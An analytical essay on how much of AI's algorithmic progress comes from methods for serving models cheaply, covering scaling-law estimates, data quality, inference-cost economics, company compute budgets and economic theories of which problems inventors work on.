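The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The second row compares two rules for using a larger budget. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* implied in 2020 that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from formulas, assuming that developers switched from the first rule to the second, but they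 don't know how many did.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of this research, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the target. Small errors in α matter a great deal over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the total.

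Neither of those changes was a way to serve models cheaply. The Transformer is even at a disadvantage during decoding, because its KV cache grows with the text while an LSTM's memory stays the same size. The last row of the table does include the mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it themselves, but used an estimate from other studies that it doubles efficiency. On a log scale, that doubling is about 9% of the total.

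These results also show that algorithmic progress can appear steady even when new inventions don't arrive steadily. A mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, because its advantage grows as budgets increase. Its advantage over a dense Transformer stays at a factor of two.

Larger budgets also improve models directly. In the reconstruction, efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year while the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold. Together, they increased effective computation 8.6-fold a year, and efficiency contributed only about a third of that increase on a log scale.

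### The case for better data

Epoch AI collected several estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient, with central values from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year and very wide margins of error. Its own best guess, which includes training after the first stage, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Epoch AI also considers what could explain such a rate. At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have improved almost a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design and different form of attention hardly seem enough to explain a gain that large.

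Better data is one possible explanation for AI progress, and Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it accounts for most of the improvement. Developers used to train models on loosely filtered web pages. They now process text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to do well. Millidge also sees signs that changes in model design have begun to matter more, and cites DeepSeek's latent attention as an example. But the main benefit of that method is a smaller cache, so it is weak evidence of more efficient training.

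Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then comparing their scores on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Changing both was equivalent to about a 15-fold increase, far less than 12 × 3.7, so the gains overlap here too.

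DeepSeek-V3 used about 300,000 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, and the balance could be different at that scale. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, because they have little capacity to waste. They also argue that the main value of new designs, including mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and FlashAttention, was to make larger computing budgets usable at all. An experiment with small computing budgets can't detect that benefit.

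Grouped-query attention, which Meta used in Llama 3, also showed no gain in their experiment, as expected for a method that shrinks the KV cache. Patel and Han studied mainly filtered web text, so their result doesn't cover text written by models, where cheap serving could have helped produce better data.

Distillation can also inflate the figures. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. A study that counted only the student's training would record a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, even though the strongest models had not improved.

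Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, therefore separates catching up from progress at the frontier. Between 2023 and 2025, the least computation any developer needed to train a model to a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave about 60-fold, but individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so neither number is precise. Scher expects catching up to be faster than frontier progress partly because strong models can generate training data for weaker ones. Catching up is the same access effect, measured in training computation instead of price.

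### What serving methods could claim

None of these studies isolates the methods that developers invented to cut serving costs. A rough way to judge their size is to ask how many months of ordinary progress each gain is worth. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then

months = 12 × ln(gain) ÷ ln(3)

| Method | Gain | Where it applies | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit | up to 2 | Reading weights in decode | up to 8 |
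| Speculative decoding, Llama 3 70B | 1.66 | Serving | 6 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.34 | Ordinary training | 3 |
| Drafted rollouts | 1.41 | Reinforcement learning | 4 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2 to 5 | Ordinary training | 8 to 18 |

Threefold a year is close to the estimate for inference in *The Price of Progress* and to Ho and colleagues' estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one figure measures the cost of running models and another the cost of training them. If the rate were 10-fold, as Epoch AI guesses, every entry in the table would shrink by about half.

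Each gain also happens only once, while progress continues every year. Cutting weights from 16 bits to 4 could at most quadruple the speed of reading them. Together with speculative decoding, that would equal about 21 months of falling prices, slightly longer than the period *The Price of Progress* covers. This is a generous upper limit, because providers adopted the methods at different times and the savings apply to only part of the cost. But it shows that serving methods could plausibly account for a large share of the algorithmic part of the fall in prices.

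Methods developed for serving account for a much smaller share of progress in ordinary training. 8-bit arithmetic would account for about three months of progress even if it had come entirely from serving, which it didn't. The mixture-of-experts design contributed more, but researchers developed it to save on training. On this evidence, methods developed for serving probably account for only a few percent of the gains in training efficiency over the past decade.

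Most of these estimates largely leave out post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about the computation they use there for anyone to work out a reliable trend. The gains may be large. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved as much on tests such as GPQA Diamond as they would have with 10 times the training computation. Efficient decoding also matters most in post-training. The faster rollouts in the table are worth only a few months, but they use just one method, and a laboratory without efficient serving software would have to give up several. Studies that count operations also miss methods, such as FlashAttention, that save time without reducing arithmetic. The few percent is therefore an estimate for ordinary training, and the share in post-training could be considerably higher.

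## Are the savings spent on stronger models, or does designing for cheap serving hold them back?

On September 22, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and said they would cost its top business customers half as much as the previous versions. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same day and said it cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI had released Grok 4.7 a day earlier, promoting it mainly on price for performance, and that the OpenAI and Anthropic releases eliminated much of that advantage within 24 hours. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released earlier that month, was by then the most used model on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models.

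OpenAI had also found a large saving in June. Its engineers told colleagues that new optimizations had more than halved the cost of running existing models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half*. With these optimizations, serving ChatGPT visitors without an account at one point took only a couple of hundred Nvidia chips. But such visitors probably account for little of ChatGPT's use, because OpenAI limits what they can do. It was still unclear whether the full product would benefit as much, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*.

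If the cost of the guest service roughly halved, cutting it to 200 chips would have freed a few hundred at most. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about half of it for inference. Halving the cost of all inference, by contrast, would have freed the equivalent of more than 400,000 chips if demand stayed the same.

### Why cheaper tokens may not free any chips

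In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power found so many new uses. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. For AI, it depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a company halves the number of chips it needs per token and halves its price too. If demand has elasticity e, then

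tokens sold = 2^e × tokens sold before

chips needed = 2^(e − 1) × chips needed before

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41% more tokens and the company needs 29% fewer chips. At 1, they buy twice as many, so the saving frees no chips. At 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many, so the company needs 41% more chips. Its revenue also rises by 41%, so it could still pay for more research, but it would have to find the chips elsewhere.

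Evidence on the elasticity is mixed. According to Mills, the trading firm Citadel Securities found that cheaper tokens were increasing both usage and total spending on AI, which suggests an elasticity above 1. Use of V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter rose by 172% in a week, but some of the growth probably came from customers switching from other models, which doesn't increase total demand for chips.

Data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, are less encouraging for AI companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September. They would have had to use 69% more tokens to keep their spending constant. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly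 10% in August. If the prices they paid fell by 30% that month, they used about 29% more tokens, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.7. This estimate is crude, because businesses had little time to find new uses within a month and the average price also falls when customers switch to smaller models.

Many did switch. Frontier models' share of usage on Ramp's platform fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and some companies began steering employees towards mid-tier models by default. A customer who finds last year's best performance good enough at a tenth of the price has little reason to pay for this year's best. If enough customers make that choice, cheap serving could reduce the revenue that funds stronger models.

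Anthropic's accounts suggest the opposite so far. The company estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, yet revenue still grew by $5.4 billion and the compute bill grew too. Customers also seem to want new models, since *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80% of the company's revenue came from models no more than six months old. That gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to keep training, although a new model can be a cheap one rather than the strongest.

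OpenAI has publicly described using one saving to reach more users, a clear case of the access effect. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the company cut the computation needed to run a ChatGPT memory feature about fivefold and said this made it possible to start offering the feature to people who don't pay.

### Amodei's argument for reinvestment

The best-known argument that savings go into stronger models comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones at a lower training cost. Amodei expected the industry to need more chips, while many people had concluded that it would need fewer. He called an efficiency improvement a compute multiplier, and said that every frontier company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x and occasionally one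 of about 10x.

Amodei illustrated the effect with invented figures. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can reach 60% for $50 million. If it still spends $100 million, it gets a model that would previously have cost $200 million, which on this curve solves about 66%. Amodei argued that the extra ability is worth so much that companies put all their efficiency gains into smarter models and also increase their budgets, limited only by how much money they have.

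This argument combines the performance effect with a prediction about how companies behave. It fits the history of training budgets, but it concerns improvements in training efficiency. Amodei added that such improvements also make inference cheaper, and gave the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat the original GPT-4 on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. He did not argue that savings in serving alone pay for more training. He was also defending export controls on chips, which would matter less if efficient companies needed fewer chips.

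### Where the compute went

If companies reinvest as Amodei described, research compute should keep growing even as serving becomes more efficient. The available figures come from press reports, company filings and outside estimates, and definitions of research vary among them.

| Company and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
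| OpenAI, 2025 | about the same as serving | $8.4 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | up to about $6 billion | under $3 billion | under a third |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from documents that the company showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years, at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed two years, for a total of $2 billion, and added $3 billion for training. The serving figure probably omits what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so serving's true share was higher. The 2025 serving cost comes from Sacra. Epoch AI compiled the figures for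 MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

OpenAI's serving share roughly doubled in 2025, but this is weaker evidence against Amodei than it seems, because Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing power grew about fourfold that year. If the spending shares also describe how OpenAI used its chips, serving compute grew between seven- and eightfold and took most of the new chips, but research compute still grew nearly threefold.

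The balance may shift back toward training. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while Sacra reports a projected inference cost of $14.1 billion. If both figures hold, serving will take about 28% of that spending. A longer-term forecast, in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, put training expenses at nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade.

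Anthropic offers better evidence of reinvestment. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so serving cost at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in 2025 by Epoch AI's figures. If everything that didn't go to serving went to research, Anthropic spent on research compute at almost three times its 2025 rate. Better engineering can't explain the whole fall in serving cost per dollar, since the figures come from different sources and the company also sold newer models and may have improved its margins. But the fall left much more money for research, and Anthropic seems to have used a lot of it that way.

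OpenAI's research, by contrast, depended heavily on investors. According to TechSpot, its total research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, which exceeded its revenue that year, while the cost of serving customers and other costs of sales rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that in the five months after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion of it on inference. Halving the inference bill would have freed $2 billion in those five months and $4.2 billion over the whole of 2025. The full-year saving would have been enough to increase research compute by half, but OpenAI nearly tripled its research compute with new money and new chips.

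Money also moves between serving and training more easily than hardware does. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves heavy workloads on cheaper infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that the cheaper infrastructure might still use top-end chips, since these are often the most cost-efficient. If it uses lesser chips, the ones freed by more efficient serving can't simply be moved to training the next flagship. They would still be useful for generating rollouts, which is the same kind of work as serving.

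Research compute kept growing at both companies, which rules out the simplest form of the sceptics' case, that efficiency gains go only to customers. But none of these budgets can show what a company would have spent on research if serving had stayed expensive.

### Training a smaller model for longer

Serving costs can also affect a model's design before training. A company that expects heavy use may choose a model smaller than the best one its training budget could produce, because extra parameters make every token more expensive to serve.

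Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size and data of DeepMind's Chinchilla, takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion operations, or 5.9 × 10²³. Serving users 10 trillion tokens takes 2 × 70 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.4 × 10²⁴, more than twice as many. Halving the model's size would save 7 × 10²³ operations in serving, more than the whole training run used.

How much ability does the company give up? Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated a formula for prediction error in 2024 by reanalysing DeepMind's experiments:

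error = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A smaller model raises the second term, and more training text lowers the third. With this formula and the usual rules for counting operations, the company's choices look like this:

| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training operations (10²³) | Serving operations (10²³) | Total (10²³) | Predicted error |
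|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 14.0 | 19.9 | 1.974 |
| 35 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 1.979 |
| 35 | 3.65 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 1.974 |
| 130 | 2.55 | 19.9 | none | 19.9 | 1.943 |

In the second row, the company halves the model's size and trains it on twice as much text with the same training budget. The error rises by 0.005. A well-balanced model with about 17% less training computation would do equally well, so at threefold progress a year, the loss equals about two months of progress. In the third row, the company trains the small model for longer, until it matches the large one. That adds 1.8 × 10²³ operations to training and saves 7 × 10²³ in serving.

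The last row shows a laboratory that uses all its computation for training and serves no customers. Its model is clearly better, mainly because it has over three times as much computation for training. The comparison shows how much serving takes from a fixed supply of chips, but it leaves out the revenue from customers, which may be what pays for so many chips.

Meta's researchers argued for small models when they introduced LLaMA in 2023. Among models of equal quality, they said, a company with many users should prefer the one that runs fastest over the one that trains fastest. Their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after training on a trillion tokens, about seven times the usual recommendation. Their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. Later that year, Sardana and colleagues added expected use to the scaling formula and concluded that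 a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla study recommended. They trained 47 models to test this and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

The sacrifice grows when a small model is trained on much more data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, and by the same formula a well-balanced model could have matched it with less than a fifth of the training computation. This is only a rough estimate, because such extreme ratios of data to model size lie far outside the experiments behind the formula. However, Meta kept its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, close to the best balance and trained only the smaller models for much longer. A company that can afford both can make one model cheap to serve and build another for peak ability.

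A smaller model may not be worse in use. The 35-billion-parameter model can write twice as many tokens for the same serving cost, and on problems where longer reasoning helps, that could easily outweigh a difference of 0.005 in prediction error. Training a smaller model for longer lowers performance somewhat for a fixed training budget but often improves it for a fixed serving budget.

### Did flagship models shrink?

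For about two years after GPT-4, the strongest models on sale seem to have become smaller. Press reports gave GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion parameters. In late 2024, Erdil estimated for Epoch AI that GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. He inferred these figures from the models' prices and output speeds, so either could be wrong by a factor of two or so. Amodei's description of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a mid-sized model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train provides some support.

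These smaller models were better than GPT-4, so making models smaller didn't stop progress. Developers had found better data and training methods, and could build stronger models with fewer parameters. The same methods might have made a larger model stronger still, and OpenAI tested this with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million to $500 million. That is most of what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on the final training of all the models it released in that period. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times its price for GPT-4o. Within two months of releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API and offered the much cheaper GPT-4.1 as a replacement.

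The pressure to serve models cheaply did not stop OpenAI from training GPT-4.5, a very large model, but it probably shortened the time that developers could use it. GPT-4.5 was expensive, and it also did worse on mathematics and science tests than o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. If GPT-4.5 had been far ahead on the tasks customers cared about most, more of them might have paid the high price.

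By 2026 the largest open models had grown again. Sacra reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its predecessor, K2, had about 1 trillion. DeepSeek's flagship grew 2.4-fold between V3 and V4-Pro, but its active parameters grew by only about a third, so the computation needed to serve it rose far less than its size.

Developers have also continued to train small models for longer. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 16 billion parameters to generate each token, which works out to about 2,800 training tokens per active parameter. That is far above the usual recommendation of 20, although the recommendation applies to dense models, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable.

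It is harder to tell whether the leading American models have grown, because their developers don't publish sizes. Anthropic still sells models at very different prices. Sacra lists a million output tokens at $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 probably costs more to run than the other two, though Anthropic may also charge more because customers will pay it.

### Models that never reach customers

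A laboratory can avoid the compromise by training a large model and never serving it. In the Latent Space interview, a host asked Jeff Dean whether Google was keeping an unreleased Ultra, the largest size in its original Gemini range, and distilling smaller models from it. Dean mentioned internal models that Google doesn't necessarily intend to release, but he didn't give their size. Google could therefore be distilling from a very large unserved model, but Dean did not confirm that it is.

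Amodei described a similar practice across the industry. He wrote that companies have many more chips than they use for the models they announce, and sometimes use the extra ones to train larger models that aren't ready yet or that need more than one attempt. If those models count, a laboratory's strongest model may be well ahead of the ones customers see, and the sizes of models on sale are weak evidence of how much designing for cheap serving has held research back.

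But a model that isn't served to customers still costs money to run. Researchers run it to test it, to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning and to produce training data for other models. Doubling its active parameters roughly doubles the arithmetic needed for each token. The model also earns nothing directly, and the laboratory doesn't see the wide range of failures that users would expose. A laboratory can justify such a model most easily when it will be used to train several products.

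Not every successful model needs a larger one to help train it. In response to rumours, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that was among the strongest available in 2024, and Anthropic could afford to serve it widely.

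## Would a laboratory without customers have found the same methods?

Anthropic had customers, which gave it an obvious reason to want a strong model of moderate size. A laboratory that sold nothing would still have had to pay for its chips, but it is unclear whether that expense would have led it to the same methods. This is a version of an old question in economics about what decides which problems inventors work on.

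### What steers invention

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for centuries, and Hicks thought this helped explain why so many inventions saved labour. In AI the expensive input is chip time, so his theory predicts that any laboratory that finds chips expensive will invent methods that save chip time, whether or not it has customers.

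Later economists objected that a business wants to lower its total costs and doesn't care which cost falls. W. E. G. Salter, quoted in Rosenberg's *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), argued that when wages rise, a business welcomes an invention that saves capital as much as one that saves labour. By this argument, a large serving bill would make OpenAI keener to cut any expense, including training and salaries, so the bill alone can't explain why engineers worked on the KV cache.

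Rosenberg thought that businesses always want to cut costs, so this desire does little to explain which inventions appear when. He looked instead for events that drew engineers' attention to a particular problem. For example, in 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited a steel that could cut metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the maximum for heavy cuts had been about 20. Existing lathes couldn't withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned them, and some of the new mechanisms went well beyond what the steel required.

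AI chips have a similar imbalance. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that Nvidia's H100 does more than twice as many operations a second as its predecessor, the A100, but both have at most 80 GB of memory. Anyone who generates a lot of text runs into this memory limit. Until laboratories began training models to reason at length, around 2024, few of them had much reason to generate text in bulk except to serve users. Google's Shazeer was already working on the problem in 2019, so serving users probably brought it to researchers' attention several years sooner than they would otherwise have noticed it.

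Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, describes two forces that can pull in opposite directions. High prices encourage inventions that save scarce inputs, while a large market encourages inventions that work with abundant ones, because more people will use them. How easily one input can replace another determines which force is stronger. The size of the market is where customers matter most for AI, since a method costs the same to develop whether a laboratory uses it on a million tokens or a trillion. Developing it pays if

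share of the bill saved × yearly bill > cost of development

Anthropic's inference cost about $2.7 billion in 2025, so a 1% cut would have saved $27 million. To train Beam, Reflection used up to 8,576 chips to generate rollouts for four weeks, which would cost at most $11.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. Halving that cost would save almost $6 million, which is well worth some engineering, but a 1% cut would save $115,000, less than a good engineer's yearly pay.

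A laboratory without customers would therefore still look for large savings but ignore many small ones. The small ones add up, since twenty improvements of 2% each cut a bill by a third.

People also tend to improve the techniques they already use. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz made this point in 1969, and *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) connects it to Hicks's theory. A laboratory that trained models but seldom ran them would learn little about running them cheaply, even if it had much to gain from knowing how.

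### Pressures that don't come from customers

Researchers invented the sparse mixture-of-experts layer and 16-bit training to get larger models from the same computation, so a training budget was enough to motivate both. Universities have so few chips that they often have to shrink a model before they can study it. Memory and battery life limit what a model can do on a phone. Phone makers have customers too, but the phone's owner pays for the electricity, so no provider pays to run the model.

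A laboratory's own rollouts and research agents now also put a lot of pressure on it to cut the cost of running models. This pressure was much weaker when engineers developed most of the methods described so far.

Governments can also make chips scarce. Rosenberg collected cases in which losing a supply led to an invention. In the First World War, for example, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, so Germany perfected a way of making them from nitrogen in the air. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. The Chinese firms it affected raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. But patents don't show whether the firms were learning to use less of a restricted product or to make it themselves, and only using less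 resembles making AI more efficient. Rosenberg thought some constraints had been good for those who faced them, but he called it nonsense to say that new constraints are good for you.

DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity leading to efficiency. Internet Governance Project (2025) cites a researcher who has worked in both China and the United States and found that Chinese laboratories, short of advanced chips, had turned to getting more out of each one. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) counters that American companies also constantly make their models more efficient, and that scarcity harms those it affects too. DeepSeek's H800 chips allow a more specific test. To comply with export rules, Nvidia had slowed the links between H800s but left their memory and their 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek limited how many machines each token's experts could be on, which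 was a direct response to the slow links. Latent attention saves memory, which the export rules had not reduced, and DeepSeek presented it as a way to make inference cheaper. The company also charged so little for V2 that Chinese competitors cut their prices. However, it depended on customers less than most developers did, because the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its early research. Chip scarcity probably explains a good deal about how DeepSeek trained its models, but the wish to serve them cheaply explains latent attention better.

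### Inventors and their motives

| Method | Developed by | Kind of organisation | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts, 1991 | MIT and Toronto | University | Faster learning |
| Model compression, 2006 | Cornell | University | Run ensembles on small devices and at high volume |
| Distillation, 2015 | Google | Company with mass products | Serve an ensemble to many users |
| 8-bit inference chip, 2015 | Google | Company with mass products | Make voice search affordable |
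| Sparse mixture-of-experts, 2017 | Google | Company with mass products | More parameters for the same computation |
| 16-bit training, 2017 | Nvidia and Baidu | Chip maker and company with mass products | Train larger networks |
| Multi-query attention, 2019 | Google | Company with mass products | Faster decode |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Mainly Stanford | University | Faster training, longer texts |
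| GPTQ, 2022 | IST Austria, ETH Zurich, Neural Magic | Mainly universities | Run very large models on one chip |
| Speculative decoding, 2022 | Google | Company with mass products | Faster decode |
| PagedAttention, 2023 | Mainly Berkeley | University | Serve more requests per chip |
| Latent attention, 2024 | DeepSeek | Company without mass products at the time | Cheaper inference, longer texts |
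| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | Meta | Company with mass products | Learn more from the same text |

Eight of these thirteen methods were meant to make models cheaper or easier to run. Google developed four of the eight, universities and research institutes three, and DeepSeek one. An inventor evidently doesn't need customers to work on inference. But without Google's work, multi-query attention and speculative decoding would probably have come later. Google employed an unusual number of the field's best researchers, however, so it might have led even if it had no customers.

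*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues a broader set of 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Companies developed 29 of them and academics seven. The companies' large share is only limited evidence for the role of commerce, because 22 of the 36 appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the market for language models was still small. Judging by their stated purposes, only three were mainly meant to make inference cheaper: grouped-query attention, latent attention and a method for running models in 8 bits. Barnett looked only at innovations used in the first stage of training, so the list leaves out most serving methods.

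Barnett also estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more hardware than eight H100 chips. The estimates cover the published experiments but leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so researchers used more computation in practice. But Barnett notes that they could probably have managed with less if they had needed to. A laboratory without revenue could therefore have paid for the computation behind many of these discoveries.

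### Three methods from universities

FlashAttention is the clearest case of a method that a laboratory without customers could have found. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) wanted to train models faster and on longer texts. In one test on a version of GPT-2, their method did 13% more arithmetic than ordinary attention but moved 4.4 GB through the chip's main memory instead of 40.3 GB, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. It trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as standard software. It also produced the first Transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens, with a score of 61.4%. The imbalance between arithmetic and memory that slows decode also slowed training, so researchers who never served a model to users had reason to notice it.

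*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for rounding the weights of a finished model. It was motivated by the size of GPT-3, whose weights fill 326 GB at 16 bits, more than any single chip could hold. Simple rounding worked at 8 bits but lost too much accuracy below that. GPTQ rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error. In about four hours on one chip, it could reduce a model with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy. At 3 bits, the weights took up about 66 GB and fit on a single A100, and the model generated text about 3.25 times as fast.

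Frantar and colleagues hoped to make large models available to more people. None of them ran a chatbot, although one also worked for Neural Magic, a company that sold software for efficient inference. Their method cuts the cost of serving a model, but they said they wanted it because a model was too big for the available machine, a reason that applies to any small laboratory.

The influence of commerce is harder to separate out in the case of PagedAttention. Kwon and colleagues open their paper with the high cost of hosted services, citing an estimate that answering a request with a language model can cost ten times as much as a keyword search. In existing software, only 20% to 38% of the memory set aside for the KV cache held actual tokens. By wasting less of that memory, the paper's system served two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same speed for each user.

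The researchers also had users of their own. The blog post *vLLM*, by Kwon, Li and colleagues, describes a free public chatbot, Vicuna, which a research group called LMSYS served from a limited number of chips sponsored by universities. Traffic grew as much as fivefold, and the new software halved the number of chips needed to handle it. The system answered about 30,000 requests a day. Demand from these users was essential, even though none of them paid. Commerce still played a part, since Google, Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund the research, and the popularity of ChatGPT was a large part of why people wanted to try chatbots.

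### Public models without paying users

BLOOM and Apertus were designed by publicly funded projects that had no serving revenue to protect. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The model uses all 176 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on about 366 billion tokens.

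BLOOM was expensive to run. It had 70 layers with 112 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide, so at 16 bits its cache took

2 × 70 × 112 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4.0 MB per token

BLOOM caches about 57 times as much data per token as DeepSeek-V3. Multi-query attention, which Google had described three years earlier, would have cut BLOOM's cache by a factor of 112. BLOOM was also large for the amount of text it was trained on. With the same training computation, BigScience could have trained a model with about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would probably have been better and three times cheaper to run.

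The lack of customers probably doesn't explain BLOOM's design, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, which was almost the same size, also used ordinary attention and learned from about 300 billion tokens. The Chinchilla study, which showed that such models were too large for their data, appeared just after BLOOM's training had begun. BigScience's researchers thought hard about efficiency, and called their paper on the model's design *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* They had a fixed grant of computer time, so they concentrated on training, much as Rosenberg would have predicted.

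Work on cheaper inference followed once people tried to use BLOOM. Frantar and colleagues credit the release of BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B with prompting researchers to look for affordable ways to compress very large models. BigScience members also built Petals, which runs BLOOM over the internet by splitting its layers among volunteers' computers. BLOOM thus gave outside researchers a reason to make inference cheaper, even though serving it brought in no revenue.

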